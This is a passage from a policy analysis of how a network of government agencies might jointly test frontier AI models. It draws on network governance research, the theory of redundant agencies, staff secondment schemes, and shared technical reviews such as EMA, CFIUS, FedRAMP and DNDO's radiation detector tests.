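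They also reported that lead agencies and coordinating bodies are more often associated with effectiveness than shared governance is. This may only reflect what researchers chose to study, so it may not be good evidence for a strong centre. Among articles on a single form of governance, 21 of the 85 on lead agencies or coordinating bodies looked at effectiveness, as did three of the 12 on shared governance, or about a quarter of each group.

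The review suggests that networks can change form if they begin with the wrong one. Provan and Kenis had expected networks to move from shared governance towards more centralised forms, and rarely back. The European network of national human rights institutions followed that pattern, moving from shared governance to a lead organisation and then to a coordinating body. Another network moved partly in the opposite direction, from a lead organisation to a mixture of lead and shared governance, while its members were repairing trust.

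### From social services to model tests

Few of these studies examine anything close to technical work. Of the articles that van den Oord and colleagues could assign to a single sector, 68 were about health and social work and only 11 about professional, scientific or technical activities.

The outcomes also differ, since a mental health network does well if its clients live better over several years, while a testing network has to deliver a correct finding within weeks. None of the studies above measured how quickly networks worked. They also compared networks with other networks, so they don't show whether a single institute would have done the same job better.

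The finding on central integration is the most likely to carry over, because evaluation networks need it for a similar reason. A client with a severe illness may see a clinic, a housing charity and a benefits office, and somebody has to notice when one undoes another's work. In an evaluation network, somebody has to notice when the cyber agency has tested an earlier version of a model than the health institute did, or when one team's prompts would have helped another. The finding on stability probably also carries over, since testers who have worked together before can skip many of the introductions and permissions.

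The theory of trust and goals is harder to apply to government agencies, because Provan and Kenis wrote about legally autonomous organisations that nobody can order to cooperate. A president or prime minister can appoint a lead agency that the other members distrust. That may get a network started, but it won't make a reluctant laboratory lend its best people.

### When duplication pays

Provan and Kenis treated a network as a way to combine different contributions, but agencies can also deliberately duplicate each other's work. The political scientist Martin Landau defended such duplication in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that overlapping agencies, which reformers usually saw as waste, could make government more reliable than any single agency, provided that the agencies fail independently. Engineers built backup parts into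 aircraft for the same reason.

Suppose one agency's test misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. Two such tests, if independent, would both miss it 4% of the time, and three would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

Real testers are never fully independent, since they read the same papers and may borrow each other's tasks. If half of the 20% miss rate comes from a blind spot that both agencies share, two tests would miss the capability about 11% of the time, which is much worse than 4% but still a large improvement on 20%. Jonathan Bendor showed in *Parallel Systems* (1985) that duplication can improve reliability even when failures are partly linked. He also studied public transport planning in three American urban areas. In one of them, Minneapolis–St Paul, two agencies backed rival plans, so each had a reason to look for errors in the other's analysis.

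A second test also raises the number of false alarms. If each agency wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the government acts on either warning, it will act wrongly on almost 10% of them. That rate is acceptable if a warning leads to another week of testing, but not if it stops a launch.

The more serious objection is that agencies respond to each other. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting used game theory to model agencies that choose how much effort to make and whose goals may differ from those of the politician who assigned the task. If an agency expects another to do the work, it may do less itself. In the example above, if two agencies each relax until they miss 45% of dangerous capabilities, together they will miss about 20%, the same share as one careful agency would miss at half the cost.

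Ting found that duplication can help when all the agencies' preferences differ from the politician's, because a second agency offers some protection against the first. Duplication is less useful when even one agency wants roughly what the politician wants. A government with a tester it can trust might therefore do better to fund that tester properly than to add a less committed second one. The case for using two testers is much stronger if the only ones available belong to a ministry that promotes the AI industry and a security agency that favors secrecy.

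Free-riding should also be easier to limit in model testing than in most public work. A coordinator can require each agency to submit its results before seeing the other's, and can give both a model with a known dangerous capability to check whether they find it. Duplicate testing mainly takes up the time of scarce specialists, but automated question sets need little of that time. Duplication therefore makes most sense for automated tests and for the few findings that a minister is about to act on.

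### Tools for agencies that overlap

The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi took a middle position in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They observed that the US Congress often gives several agencies related powers, and that merging those agencies is seldom politically possible and can destroy useful expertise. They preferred to keep the agencies and improve coordination through consultation, written agreements, joint policymaking and White House supervision.

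Their best example is close to technical testing. The Environmental Protection Agency had authority over new cars' greenhouse gas emissions, and the highway safety agency NHTSA had authority over their fuel economy. President Obama announced a common policy in May 2009, and the two agencies issued joint standards in April 2010 based on a shared technical analysis. Carmakers got matching requirements, and each agency kept its own legal powers.

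It is one favourable case, and Freeman had worked on the policy in the White House. The agencies also had a president who wanted the result. Freeman and Rossi acknowledged that courts usually can't enforce written agreements between agencies, so an agency that ignores one may face nothing more than a complaint.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has turned similar advice into a checklist. Its *Government Performance Management* (2023) has eight leading practices for agencies that work together:

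- Define common outcomes.
- Ensure accountability.
- Bridge organisational cultures.
- Identify and sustain leadership.
- Clarify roles and responsibilities.
- Include relevant participants.
- Leverage resources and information.
- Develop and update written guidance and agreements.

GAO's list of practices is sensible, and a testing network that ignored it would risk problems. But GAO drew the list from earlier research and from what experts and agencies reported. It did not compare similar networks with and without each practice, and it did not rank the practices. In a 30-day window, settling who makes decisions matters more than bridging agencies' cultures, which takes years.

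Coordination can also undo the benefit of overlap. If two testing agencies agree on common outcomes, share information and write joint guidance, they may soon use the same tasks and have the same blind spots. They need common rules for access, security and reporting, since differences in these only waste time. But each agency should withhold its test questions and first results from the other until both have finished.

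## Can borrowed staff sustain expertise?

A lead agency or coordinating office rarely employs everyone it needs, so it borrows staff from other organisations for a fixed time. These staff are called secondees, or detailees in the US government. A testing body might borrow a physicist from a weapons laboratory to grade answers about nuclear devices, or an analyst from a cyber agency who knows which software flaws attackers already use. This avoids a lot of slow communication between agencies, because the grader sits beside the elicitation specialist. But the laboratory still employs the physicist and can ask for them back.

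### How a loan works

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) describes one scheme in full, and the Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026) confirms that it still applies. National governments lend officials, known as seconded national experts, to the Commission. The home employer keeps paying the salary and pension, and the Commission usually adds an allowance for living abroad. A first term lasts between six months and two years, and extensions can bring the total to four years, or six in exceptional cases. Secondees may take instructions only from the Commission and may not hold management posts, and the Commission alone approves the results of their work. They need security clearance before starting a sensitive job.

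In the United States, an agency that borrows staff normally pays for them. *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, an archived guide, explains that lending staff for free is presumptively unlawful, because Congress gave the lender its money for the lender's own purposes. An exception covers work close to the lender's own mission, so a cyber agency could probably lend an analyst for free to test models for hacking ability. The US Department of Commerce, which houses the US center, also limits staff loans between its own units to 120 days unless the lender decides in writing to continue, according to its *Reimbursable Detail Agreement Checklist*.

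Under the UK government's *Loans policy*, an official's home department pays for loans of less than six months. For longer loans, the foreign ministry (FCDO) moves the officials it borrows onto its own payroll.

Whoever writes the appraisal has some influence over the secondee. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice's *Loan Policy and Procedure* keeps people on short loans under their home department's appraisal system, whereas the FCDO assesses borrowed staff itself. In the United States, according to OPM's *Does an agency have to establish a performance plan*, an old answer from the federal personnel office, regulations don't require a performance plan or rating for someone on detail, so each agency has to find its own way to learn what its absent employee achieved. The FCDO warns that the home department decides whether to recognise a promotion earned on loan, so the promotion may not last.

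Arranging a staff loan between agencies takes two and a half to three months on average, according to 18F's *Details with Other Agencies*, a page from the handbook of a US government technology unit. A network with a 30-day window therefore can't wait for a worrying model to arrive before borrowing the right expert.

The lending agency hopes to get back an employee with new skills and useful contacts. In AI testing, it may also learn early what new models can do, which a cyber agency would want to know. These benefits are uncertain, though, and the agency loses the person's work from the first day.

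### The cost of turnover

This imbalance explains two of the main risks, that some agencies will send nobody and that others will send whoever they can most easily spare. The borrower can interview candidates, as the Commission does, but only those the lenders put forward.

The home employer can also recall borrowed staff. Under the Commission's rules, it can end a loan with three months' notice, or with none if its essential interests require it. For a cyber agency, a wave of attacks would surely qualify, and that is when ministers would most want to know whether a new model could make the attacks worse.

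Even a loan that runs to its end is costly. Suppose that a secondee stays for two years and takes six months to become productive. A quarter of the paid time then goes to learning, so the network pays four salaries for three people's work. If the post also stands empty for three months between secondees, roughly the time that 18F allows for arranging a detail, the losses grow:

| Length of term | Paid time spent learning | Productive share of the whole cycle, including a three-month gap |
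|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 40% |
| 2 years | 25% | 67% |
| 4 years | 12.5% | 82% |

With ten such posts on two-year terms, somebody leaves about every ten weeks.

The six-month learning period is an assumption, and the table counts all of it as lost. If output rises steadily from zero to full speed over that time, the loss on a two-year term is an eighth rather than a quarter. The learning period also varies by job. A nuclear physicist may grade answers well in the first week, while someone new to elicitation could need more than six months, and on a 120-day loan would leave before being much use. The table also leaves out the hours that permanent staff spend teaching each newcomer, which add to the loss.

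Longer terms reduce these losses, but only up to a point. A cyber analyst is valuable partly because they know what their agency has learned recently, and after four years away that knowledge is out of date. A few weeks of overlap between one secondee and the next would probably preserve more expertise than a fifth year would, because testers never write down much of what they know, such as which prompts worked and which result turned out to be a setup error.

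### Whose side are secondees on?

The best evidence on loyalty comes from the Commission. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) describes a survey sent in early 2011 to all 1,098 seconded national experts then working there, about 400 of whom answered. It asked how far they felt they represented the Commission and how far their own government, and how much weight they gave to the interests of each when making proposals. On balance, respondents were closer to the Commission.

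Trondal and colleagues found only weak evidence that experts seconded to the European Commission try to please their old employer because they expect to return. Treatment on the job mattered more, since secondees who felt that the Commission treated them like permanent staff also acted more like permanent staff. Murdoch and Trondal, in *Contracted government*, likewise concluded from a survey of these experts that contracted staff are mainly loyal to the institution they currently serve. But *Tensions of Governance in the European Commission* (2007) reports that secondment creates hardly any lasting attachment to the European level.

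These answers are self-reported, and an expert who passes drafts to a ministry at home is unlikely to say so in a survey. Nearly two thirds of those contacted also did not reply. However, Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found in *Representative bureaucracy* that secondees from countries that prefer national to European powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. So divided loyalty may be a small problem unless the lender and borrower want different things.

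In *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels*, Suvarierol and van den Berg surveyed 90 current and former Dutch secondees to the European Commission and interviewed 28 of them. The interviews show the secondees' ties to home more clearly than the survey scores do. One secondee regarded the Commission as the boss but was careful about criticising the Netherlands, knowing they would return there. Another said that a secondee can alert colleagues at home to the Commission's plans, which gives them time to prepare amendments or even "sabotage strategies". More than half of the current secondees used their Dutch contacts every week.

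The Commission wants much of that contact because a secondee can telephone a ministry and quickly find out whether a proposal would work in practice. In a testing body, an analyst on loan could similarly check a model's suggested attack with colleagues at the cyber agency. But the analyst may also reveal details of an unreleased model, which the developer might have agreed to share only with the testers. A network needs to settle beforehand what information secondees may share with their home agencies, since a general promise of loyalty doesn't specify this.

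The Dutch study also casts doubt on what lenders gain. Dutch government organisations spent an estimated €3 million a year on the salaries of seconded staff, but an average of two years after their secondments ended, only 27 of 43 former secondees still worked for the organisation that had sent them. In their current jobs, 17.5% of the former secondees never used their Commission contacts, and another 25% used them about once a year. Around half said their home organisation had shown too little interest while they were away. Many had expected the experience to help their careers and came back disappointed. Those whose next job matched their work in Brussels reported substantial benefits, so lenders could gain more by planning each person's return before the secondment began.

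### A center that few agencies staffed

The US National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) could hardly get other agencies to lend it staff. Congress created it in 2007, inside the Department of Homeland Security, to detect disease outbreaks early by combining information from other agencies. The law called on member agencies to provide staff but didn't require any agency to become a member.

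GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009) found that seven of NBIC's 11 partner agencies had signed a general agreement with it, but only two of the 11 had sent staff. By October 2009 only one of those two still had staff there, two people who each worked half-time. Six years later, GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that three of 19 partners provided a dedicated liaison. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the later one treated some parts of departments as separate partners, but the share was under a fifth both times.

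In 2009, GAO asked officials from 14 parts of the partner agencies about their reasons. Twelve were unsure what NBIC was for or what they would gain from taking part. Seven said NBIC's requests did not fit the staff they had. NBIC wanted senior people who understood the analysis and could decide on the spot what to share, but one agency had only one such person and needed them for its own work. Five were confused about what a detailee would do, since NBIC had first asked for scientists and later for liaison officers. The agency that ended its detail had budget trouble and also thought the arrangement had done little for the agency or the employee. NBIC officials, however, said the detailees had helped them "immeasurably".

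Both judgements can be true, because the lack of partners' staff and data weakened NBIC's products, and weak products gave partners no reason to lend staff. Without that help, NBIC took more than 98% of its material from open sources outside the federal government, such as press reports. In 2015, eight of the 11 partners with key roles in biosurveillance said that its products helped them identify outbreaks to little or no extent, mostly because they already got the information faster from each other.

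NBIC tried to work around the shortage by sending its own analysts to other agencies for up to two weeks and holding a daily conference call. Its officials did not consider these measures a substitute for people on loan, partly because agencies could restrict access to their experts in the first days of an outbreak. Helping to pay for liaisons seems to have worked better. By 2015, NBIC was doing this for three partners: the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Interior Department and the animal and plant health service. Three was also the total number of partners with a liaison.

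An AI testing body should find it easier to persuade agencies to lend staff, because most agencies can't get pre-deployment access to a frontier model elsewhere. NBIC had an unclear purpose as well as a staffing problem, and better secondment rules alone would not have saved it. Still, its record is a warning about counting on staff whom partners are merely expected to send, since five of the seven agencies that signed an agreement sent no one.

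### When lenders pay too readily

In the early 1990s, United Nations peacekeeping grew faster than the budget for headquarters staff, and governments lent the UN military officers at no charge. More than a hundred of these officers, whom the UN called gratis personnel, eventually worked in the peacekeeping department. The arrangement caused a political dispute.

Developing countries objected that only richer governments could afford to lend officers, so officers from those countries filled a large share of the posts, outside the UN's usual rules on geographical balance. The arrangement was also hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which bars staff from taking instructions from any government. In 1997 the General Assembly told the secretary-general to phase the officers out, and nearly all had left by early 1999.

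Their departure left UN headquarters short of staff. The Brahimi report, a 2000 review of UN peace operations, counted 32 military officers at headquarters to plan for and guide 27,000 troops in the field. Member states had removed the borrowed staff without paying for enough permanent posts to replace them, so the shortage resulted as much from a budget decision as from secondment.

The same imbalance could arise among agencies of one government. If a signals intelligence agency can afford to lend ten testers and the health ministry none, the network will have more expertise in cyber attacks than in pathogens, and people from one agency will make most of the daily decisions. A shared fund that reimburses every lender would limit this imbalance. It would also remove the most plausible excuse NBIC's partners gave, that they couldn't afford to take part.

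### Two counterterrorism centres

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) is the best-known case of borrowed staff working well. The government set it up in June 2003 to assess intelligence on international terrorism, with staff from 16 departments and agencies, including the police. It is based at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service, and its head reports to MI5's director general.

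An analyst on loan to JTAC brings access to their home agency's information as well as their own skill. Intelligence agencies are reluctant to hand over whole databases, but their own employee can search the records, explain how reliable a source is and ask a colleague for missing details. NBIC called its few liaisons' ability to "reach back" into their home agencies critical. A central body could not get this access by hiring on the open market, whatever salary it offered, because the access depends on the analyst still belonging to the lending agency. That tie is also the source of the worry about loyalty.

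JTAC has other advantages that NBIC lacked. The agencies that lend it staff benefit every week because they use its threat levels and warnings in their own work. It also has a powerful host and one person in charge. It is therefore closer to a lead agency with borrowed staff than to a loose partnership, and secondment alone can't explain its success.

Outsiders can't easily judge how successful JTAC has been, since most of its work is secret and there is no equivalent centre with permanent employees to compare it with. In May 2005 it lowered the national threat level, and in July suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded the next year that lowering the level had not been unreasonable given the intelligence available. JTAC has lasted more than two decades, which at least shows that agencies will keep lending staff to a body they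 find useful.

The American counterpart, the National Counterterrorism Center, had a harder time with planning. Its planning directorate was meant to turn national strategy into tasks for each department, and it relied on those departments for much of its staff. In *Toward Integrating Complex National Missions* (2010), the Project on National Security Reform, a research group funded partly by Congress, traced many of the directorate's difficulties to ambiguous authority that overlapped with the powers of the departments and the White House staff. The law that created the center bars its director from directing the execution of operations.

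A detailee from the State Department could help write a plan but could not commit the department to it. This limit matters less for analysis, because an assessment can be useful even if no other agency has agreed to act. So in AI testing, borrowed experts are probably more dependable for grading answers and interpreting results than for deciding when a test starts or whether to publish. Someone with authority has to make those decisions, whoever employs the testers.

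### Pay and hiring at the AI institutes

AI companies can outbid the EU AI Office for staff, as they can UK AISI. *Transformer*'s "Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office" reported in autumn 2025 that the office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law, was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office also had to hire EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. The posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit were vacant, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

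At that time the office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025. In 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the total at 140, about 20 short of that plan if both figures count the same people. It also reported that developers would have to provide access to their models on request, where necessary, from August 2026. The office still struggles to hire even though it belongs to one institution and has legal powers that most safety institutes lack, so a shortage of AI specialists does not prove that a network structure has failed.

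When the European Commission (2024) launched the office, it asked member states to second 20 national experts, and it recruited 27 technology specialists of its own that year. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) later offered a two-year post in the same directorate as the AI safety unit, with applications due by 25 November and a start in the first quarter of 2026. On 12 December the Commission advertised the post again, with the start moved to the second quarter. Perhaps no suitable candidate had applied, but a single post is too little to show a pattern. For 2027 the European Commission (2026) expected about 40 openings at the office for contract agents, whom it employs directly.

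UK AISI has grown faster. According to Transformer, it had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It pays more than typical civil service posts and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. Because it has all three advantages, nobody can say how much of its faster growth comes from pay. At least two people moved from the AI Office to UK AISI during 2025, so public institutes are losing staff to each other as well as candidates to companies.

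Japan has run into the pay problem within a network of agencies. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) attributes hiring difficulties to a national and global shortage of AI specialists and to restrictions on how the state may treat civil servants. The government wants to double J-AISI's staff of about 30, which includes part-timers. The report also describes J-AISI as a "virtual organization" and says that working under different information rules and several layers of governance makes it hard to respond quickly. Those information rules could prevent a secondee from opening a colleague's file even when the two work side by side.

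Secondment doesn't free a network from the limits of civil service pay, because it only moves people whom some public body already employs, and few ministries have an elicitation specialist to spare. Most of those specialists work for AI companies, and borrowing them could compromise the network's independence. The Commission's rules normally exclude secondments from profit-making employers to protect it from private interests.

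The shortage is different for nuclear physicists, pathogen researchers and intelligence analysts, because governments already employ a number of them. A testing body can reasonably borrow these experts for two years, then ask them to keep grading for a few days per model after they return to their laboratories. It should hire its elicitation specialists permanently, at whatever premium the civil service will allow, because each new secondee has to learn the job from them.

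## How have shared technical reviews fared in other fields?

Governments shared technical reviews long before they tested AI models. European countries jointly assess new medicines, and American agencies have jointly screened foreign investments, approved cloud services and tested radiation detectors. The results range from one of the world's main systems for approving medicines to a detector programme that the US government cancelled.

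### Medicines in the European Union

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) organises the assessment of new medicines, but national agencies do most of the scientific work. A company that wants to sell a medicine across the EU sends EMA one application. EMA's human medicines committee (CHMP), which has a member from each EU country, appoints two of its members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each leads a team of assessors, usually at a national agency. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, each team examines the evidence independently and writes a report listing the problems it wants the company to address. The other countries comment on these reports instead of repeating the work, so the EU gets a second assessment without the cost of one from every country.

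The committee then adopts a single opinion for the whole agency. It tries to reach consensus, but a majority is enough, so no national agency has a veto. Members who disagree can attach their reasons. The European Commission turns the opinion into a legally binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Pink Sheet's *EU CHMP Opinions And MAA Updates*.

The committee has 210 days for its assessment, or 150 if the medicine qualifies for an accelerated one. By day 120 it sends the company a list of questions, and the clock stops while the company prepares its answers. The whole process usually takes about a year. *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (Berntgen, 2024) describes a proposed reform that would cut the assessment from 210 days to 180 and the Commission's decision from 67 to 46. That would shorten the assessment by a seventh and the decision by almost a third, which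 suggests that the reformers saw more room to save time in the legal step than in the scientific one.

EMA charges the company a fee and uses part of it to pay the national agencies for their assessments, so an agency that takes on more reviews earns more. The American biosurveillance center, by contrast, depended on its partners' willingness to lend staff. Companies' fees also make up most of EMA's income, which could threaten its independence, although a company pays whether or not the committee recommends its medicine.

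The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does a similar job with its own reviewers, which allows a rare comparison between a network and a single agency. Downing, Zhang and Ross found in *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents* (2017) that the median review of medicines approved between 2011 and 2015 took 306 days at the FDA and 383 days at EMA. The network took 77 days longer, or about a quarter. But the Commission's legal step has no American equivalent, and the FDA puts far more medicines on its faster track, so sharing the scientific work may have added much less than 77 days.

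In December 2020, three authorities cleared the COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech:

| Authority | Date | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 December | Temporary permission to supply an unlicensed medicine |
| United States | 11 December | Emergency use authorisation |
| European Union | 21 December | Conditional marketing authorisation |

Britain's 19-day lead is weak evidence against the EU's shared system. Britain allowed emergency use of an unlicensed vaccine under EU medicines law, which still applied there and lets any member country make such an exception. The EU issued a licence that was valid in every member country and required the companies to keep supplying data. The companies also applied to EMA later than to the FDA, on 30 November rather than 20 November, and both authorities took 21 days from formal application to decision.

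EMA managed this because its assessors had been reading trial data since early October, before the application was complete. The Commission signed the day it received the committee's opinion. A network can evidently work much faster than its normal timetable when everyone prioritizes one case, but no agency could do this for every medicine.

The network has also survived losing a major member. The British agency had been one of EMA's busiest assessors, and before Britain left the EU, EMA had to reassign more than 370 medicines to agencies in other countries. It could do so because dozens of agencies already followed the same procedure and wrote the same kind of report.

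The EMA is good evidence that separate agencies can keep producing a single accepted finding on a schedule. It is weaker evidence that they could do so fast enough for AI. A normal medicine review takes a year, and Google might release 30 models in that time if it kept up its autumn 2026 pace. The EMA's assessors also mostly check trials that the company has already run, while AI testers have to run many experiments themselves. Companies have to hand over their data because they can't sell a new medicine in the EU without an authorisation, but British and American AI testers have no comparable power.

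### Foreign investment in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller investments, for risks to national security. For example, it might judge whether the buyer of a chip designer could obtain technology that the US military depends on. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists nine voting members, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Treasury chairs the committee and leads each case with an agency that has relevant expertise. In 2016, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), the Defense Department co-led 71 of 172 cases and the Energy Department 39, while two White House offices co-led none.

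The committee's members decide by consensus, but disagreements go up to more senior officials, and if the committee refers a deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. This reduces the risk of the deadlock that Scharpf found in Germany. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat from the buyer but has no vote. One official told GAO that a vote could make people doubt whether its assessments were impartial.

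By law, CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice. It can add 45 days for an investigation, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. Companies can instead file a shorter form, called a declaration, and get a response within 30 days. In 2025, CFIUS handled 347 filings (140 declarations and 207 notices) and investigated 114 of the notices. Not counting days when the clock was paused, it cleared 67% of the deals within the initial 30 or 45 days. Reviewers tend to use all the time they have. Notices that closed in the review stage took 45.4 days on average, and those that closed in investigation took a median of 91 days.

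The actual wait can be much longer, because companies can withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51 of them, often to gain time to negotiate safeguards. A deal that goes through the full 90 days twice takes about six months without missing a deadline. The share of notices withdrawn during investigations rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2025. Repeat filings also inflate the caseload. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) reports that total filings rose by 7% in 2025, but the number of distinct transactions hardly changed.

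CFIUS deadlines also pause when Congress fails to fund the government. Such lapses paused deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total. In the longest one, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, only parts of the Department of Homeland Security lacked funding, yet deadlines paused for the whole committee. Mondaq's *CFIUS Un-Tolled* calls this 76-day pause unprecedented, though CFIUS still cleared some cases. A network of agencies can be exposed to more budget disputes than a single institute, because a dispute over any member's funding can affect it.

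Each member agency of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) pays for its own committee staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 82 of these staff in 2011 and 91 in 2016, an increase of 11%. Cases increased by 55% over the same period, leaving about 40% more cases per person. The Treasury could not correct this because it had no authority over other members' staffing and the committee had no central budget. In 2018, GAO asked the Treasury to coordinate estimates of the staff that members needed, and Congress created a shared fund later that year. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) again found no regular coordination, this time on the staff who monitor companies after a deal. In May 2025, the Treasury committed to meetings on the subject twice a year.

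At CFIUS, work without a deadline suffered most. In 2018, officials told GAO that they could review every deal companies filed, but had too little time to look for unfiled deals or check that companies kept their promises. By 2022, the number of agreements to monitor had roughly quadrupled in a decade, and officials at three of five agencies considered their monitoring resources inadequate, according to WTTL's *CFIUS Volume Growth Calls for Reforms*. Inspectors made 79 site visits in 2024 and only 40 in 2025. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to staff losses, extra duties and early limits on travel. An AI testing network with a strict deadline for each model could easily end up testing every release on time but never building better tests.

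CFIUS has since tried to depend less on its members' goodwill. In 2025 the Treasury set up its own office of scientists, engineers and data specialists. By July 2026 the committee had reportedly introduced an internal "shot clock", which passes slow decisions up to senior officials, according to Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026). Escalation only helps if those officials settle the matter, and Covington reports that at some agencies they have instead reopened staff recommendations when a deal had seemed close to approval.

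Of the four cases, CFIUS most resembles TRAINS, because both have a chair, specialist departments and secret evidence. It shows that such a network can handle hundreds of filings a year under legal deadlines. But companies have a strong reason to cooperate with CFIUS, because the government normally won't reopen a deal that CFIUS has cleared, but can order the buyer in an unreviewed deal to sell the business years later. Outsiders can't judge how good the decisions are, since most of the evidence is confidential. And CFIUS mainly analyses documents, which agencies can divide up more easily than an AI test that needs ten rounds of prompting and grading.

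### Cloud services for the US government

The US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to review the security of the same cloud service. Congress authorised it in late 2022 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, runs the programme.

Until 2024, a company could get approval in two ways. An agency could sponsor the service and approve it for its own use, after which FedRAMP checked the file so that other agencies could rely on it. Or the company could go to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, all three of whom had to agree. Under both routes, the company chose and paid an outside assessor to do the security testing.

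The board had no legal deadline comparable to that of CFIUS. Each department supplied its own reviewers, and a service had to satisfy the most cautious of the three departments. The board took on only about a dozen services a year. Requiring a unanimous vote on every case can evidently slow down even a network of three, which fits poorly with the idea that shared governance works well in small groups.

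When the White House budget office ordered an overhaul of FedRAMP in July 2024, the programme had a large backlog and authorisations took more than a year on average, according to GSA (2025). A new, larger FedRAMP Board of up to seven officials replaced the old one. The board mainly sets requirements and oversees the programme. Senior officials no longer approve each service, and leave that work to FedRAMP's staff and the sponsoring agencies.

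FedRAMP then nearly tripled its monthly rate of authorisations. MeriTalk (2025) reported that the programme authorised 49 services in the 2024 fiscal year and 114 in the first ten months of the next. GSA's estimate of the average authorisation time fell from more than a year to about five weeks.

That last comparison is probably misleading. FedRAMP (2025) gave five weeks as the typical time for its own review of an agency's authorisation, which comes after the work done by the sponsoring agency and the company. If the earlier figure of more than a year covered the whole process, or included a long wait in the queue, the two numbers measure different things. The queue had shrunk to fewer than 15 services, which is solid evidence of progress, but a company starting the process in 2025 could not expect approval in five weeks.

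Automation can't explain most of the increase either. In spring 2025 FedRAMP launched a new route called 20x, in which companies supply evidence that software can check and don't need an agency sponsor. By July only four services had completed its pilot. Nearly all the others had used the older route, so the increase came mostly from clearing the backlog under simpler management.

Extra money does not seem to explain why FedRAMP's reviews sped up. According to GovWhitePapers, its staff fell by 50 and its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million while it was introducing 20x. If those figures are right, this is one of the few cases in which a shared review sped up while its resources shrank, and it supports the view that changing who must agree can achieve more than a larger budget.

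FedRAMP had yet to show that the new route worked for harder cases. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* described submissions that ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". According to GovWhitePapers, the programme planned to open 20x to the public in the first half of 2026 and start on the most sensitive systems that autumn. FedTech (2026) reported in February that FedRAMP was prioritising AI services, which agencies were keen to buy.

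For AI testing, FedRAMP is useful mainly as a before-and-after comparison of decision rules. It is much less useful for judging the quality of the results, because a count of authorisations doesn't measure how many approved services were insecure. Software can also check much of cloud security, such as whether a company encrypts its data. It can check an AI model's answers to automated question sets too, but not an expert's attempt to draw out instructions for a weapon.

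### Radiation detectors at American ports

President George W. Bush created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) inside the Department of Homeland Security in April 2005 to help stop people from smuggling nuclear material into the country. Officials on loan from the Energy and Defense departments, the FBI and other agencies worked alongside the department's own staff. According to FreightWaves' *GAO*, the office led the development and testing of radiation detectors, and also bought them and supported their deployment. DNDO was therefore judging equipment it wanted to buy.

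Ports already screened cargo containers with monitors that could detect radiation but could not tell a load of ceramic tiles from highly enriched uranium. DNDO planned to spend up to $1.2 billion on new monitors meant to do both. Congress blocked full-scale purchases until the secretary of homeland security certified that the new monitors would be significantly more effective, and the secretary would rely mainly on DNDO's tests.

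The department wanted 225 monitors in place by the end of 2008, so it scheduled the certification for 26 June 2007. DNDO ran its main tests in Nevada that February and March. The Energy Department's national laboratories had the most experience with nuclear materials, and the border agency, CBP, would have to use the machines. Both were concerned about their lack of involvement in planning the tests. The Energy Department had lent staff to DNDO, but this had evidently not given it much influence over the test plan. DNDO also made little use of the laboratories' earlier work. When GAO asked for reports on tests of the commercially available monitors, DNDO produced 11 of at least 54.

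GAO's Aloise and Rhodes (2007), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, told Congress that the Nevada tests were biased in favour of the new monitors. They had three main complaints:

- Before the formal tests, DNDO ran rehearsals with almost all the same materials and let the manufacturers adjust their machines to recognise them.
- The harmless radioactive materials that DNDO used to hide the dangerous ones were too weak to show where the machines would fail.
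- DNDO left out a step that border officers must take when a handheld detector gives an unclear result, namely sending the data to CBP's scientists. That put the existing equipment at a disadvantage.

The rehearsals were like giving an AI developer the test questions and letting it train its model on them. National laboratory staff had warned DNDO about the weak masking materials in November 2006, three months before the tests. DNDO replied that it couldn't get stronger ones in time for the certification.

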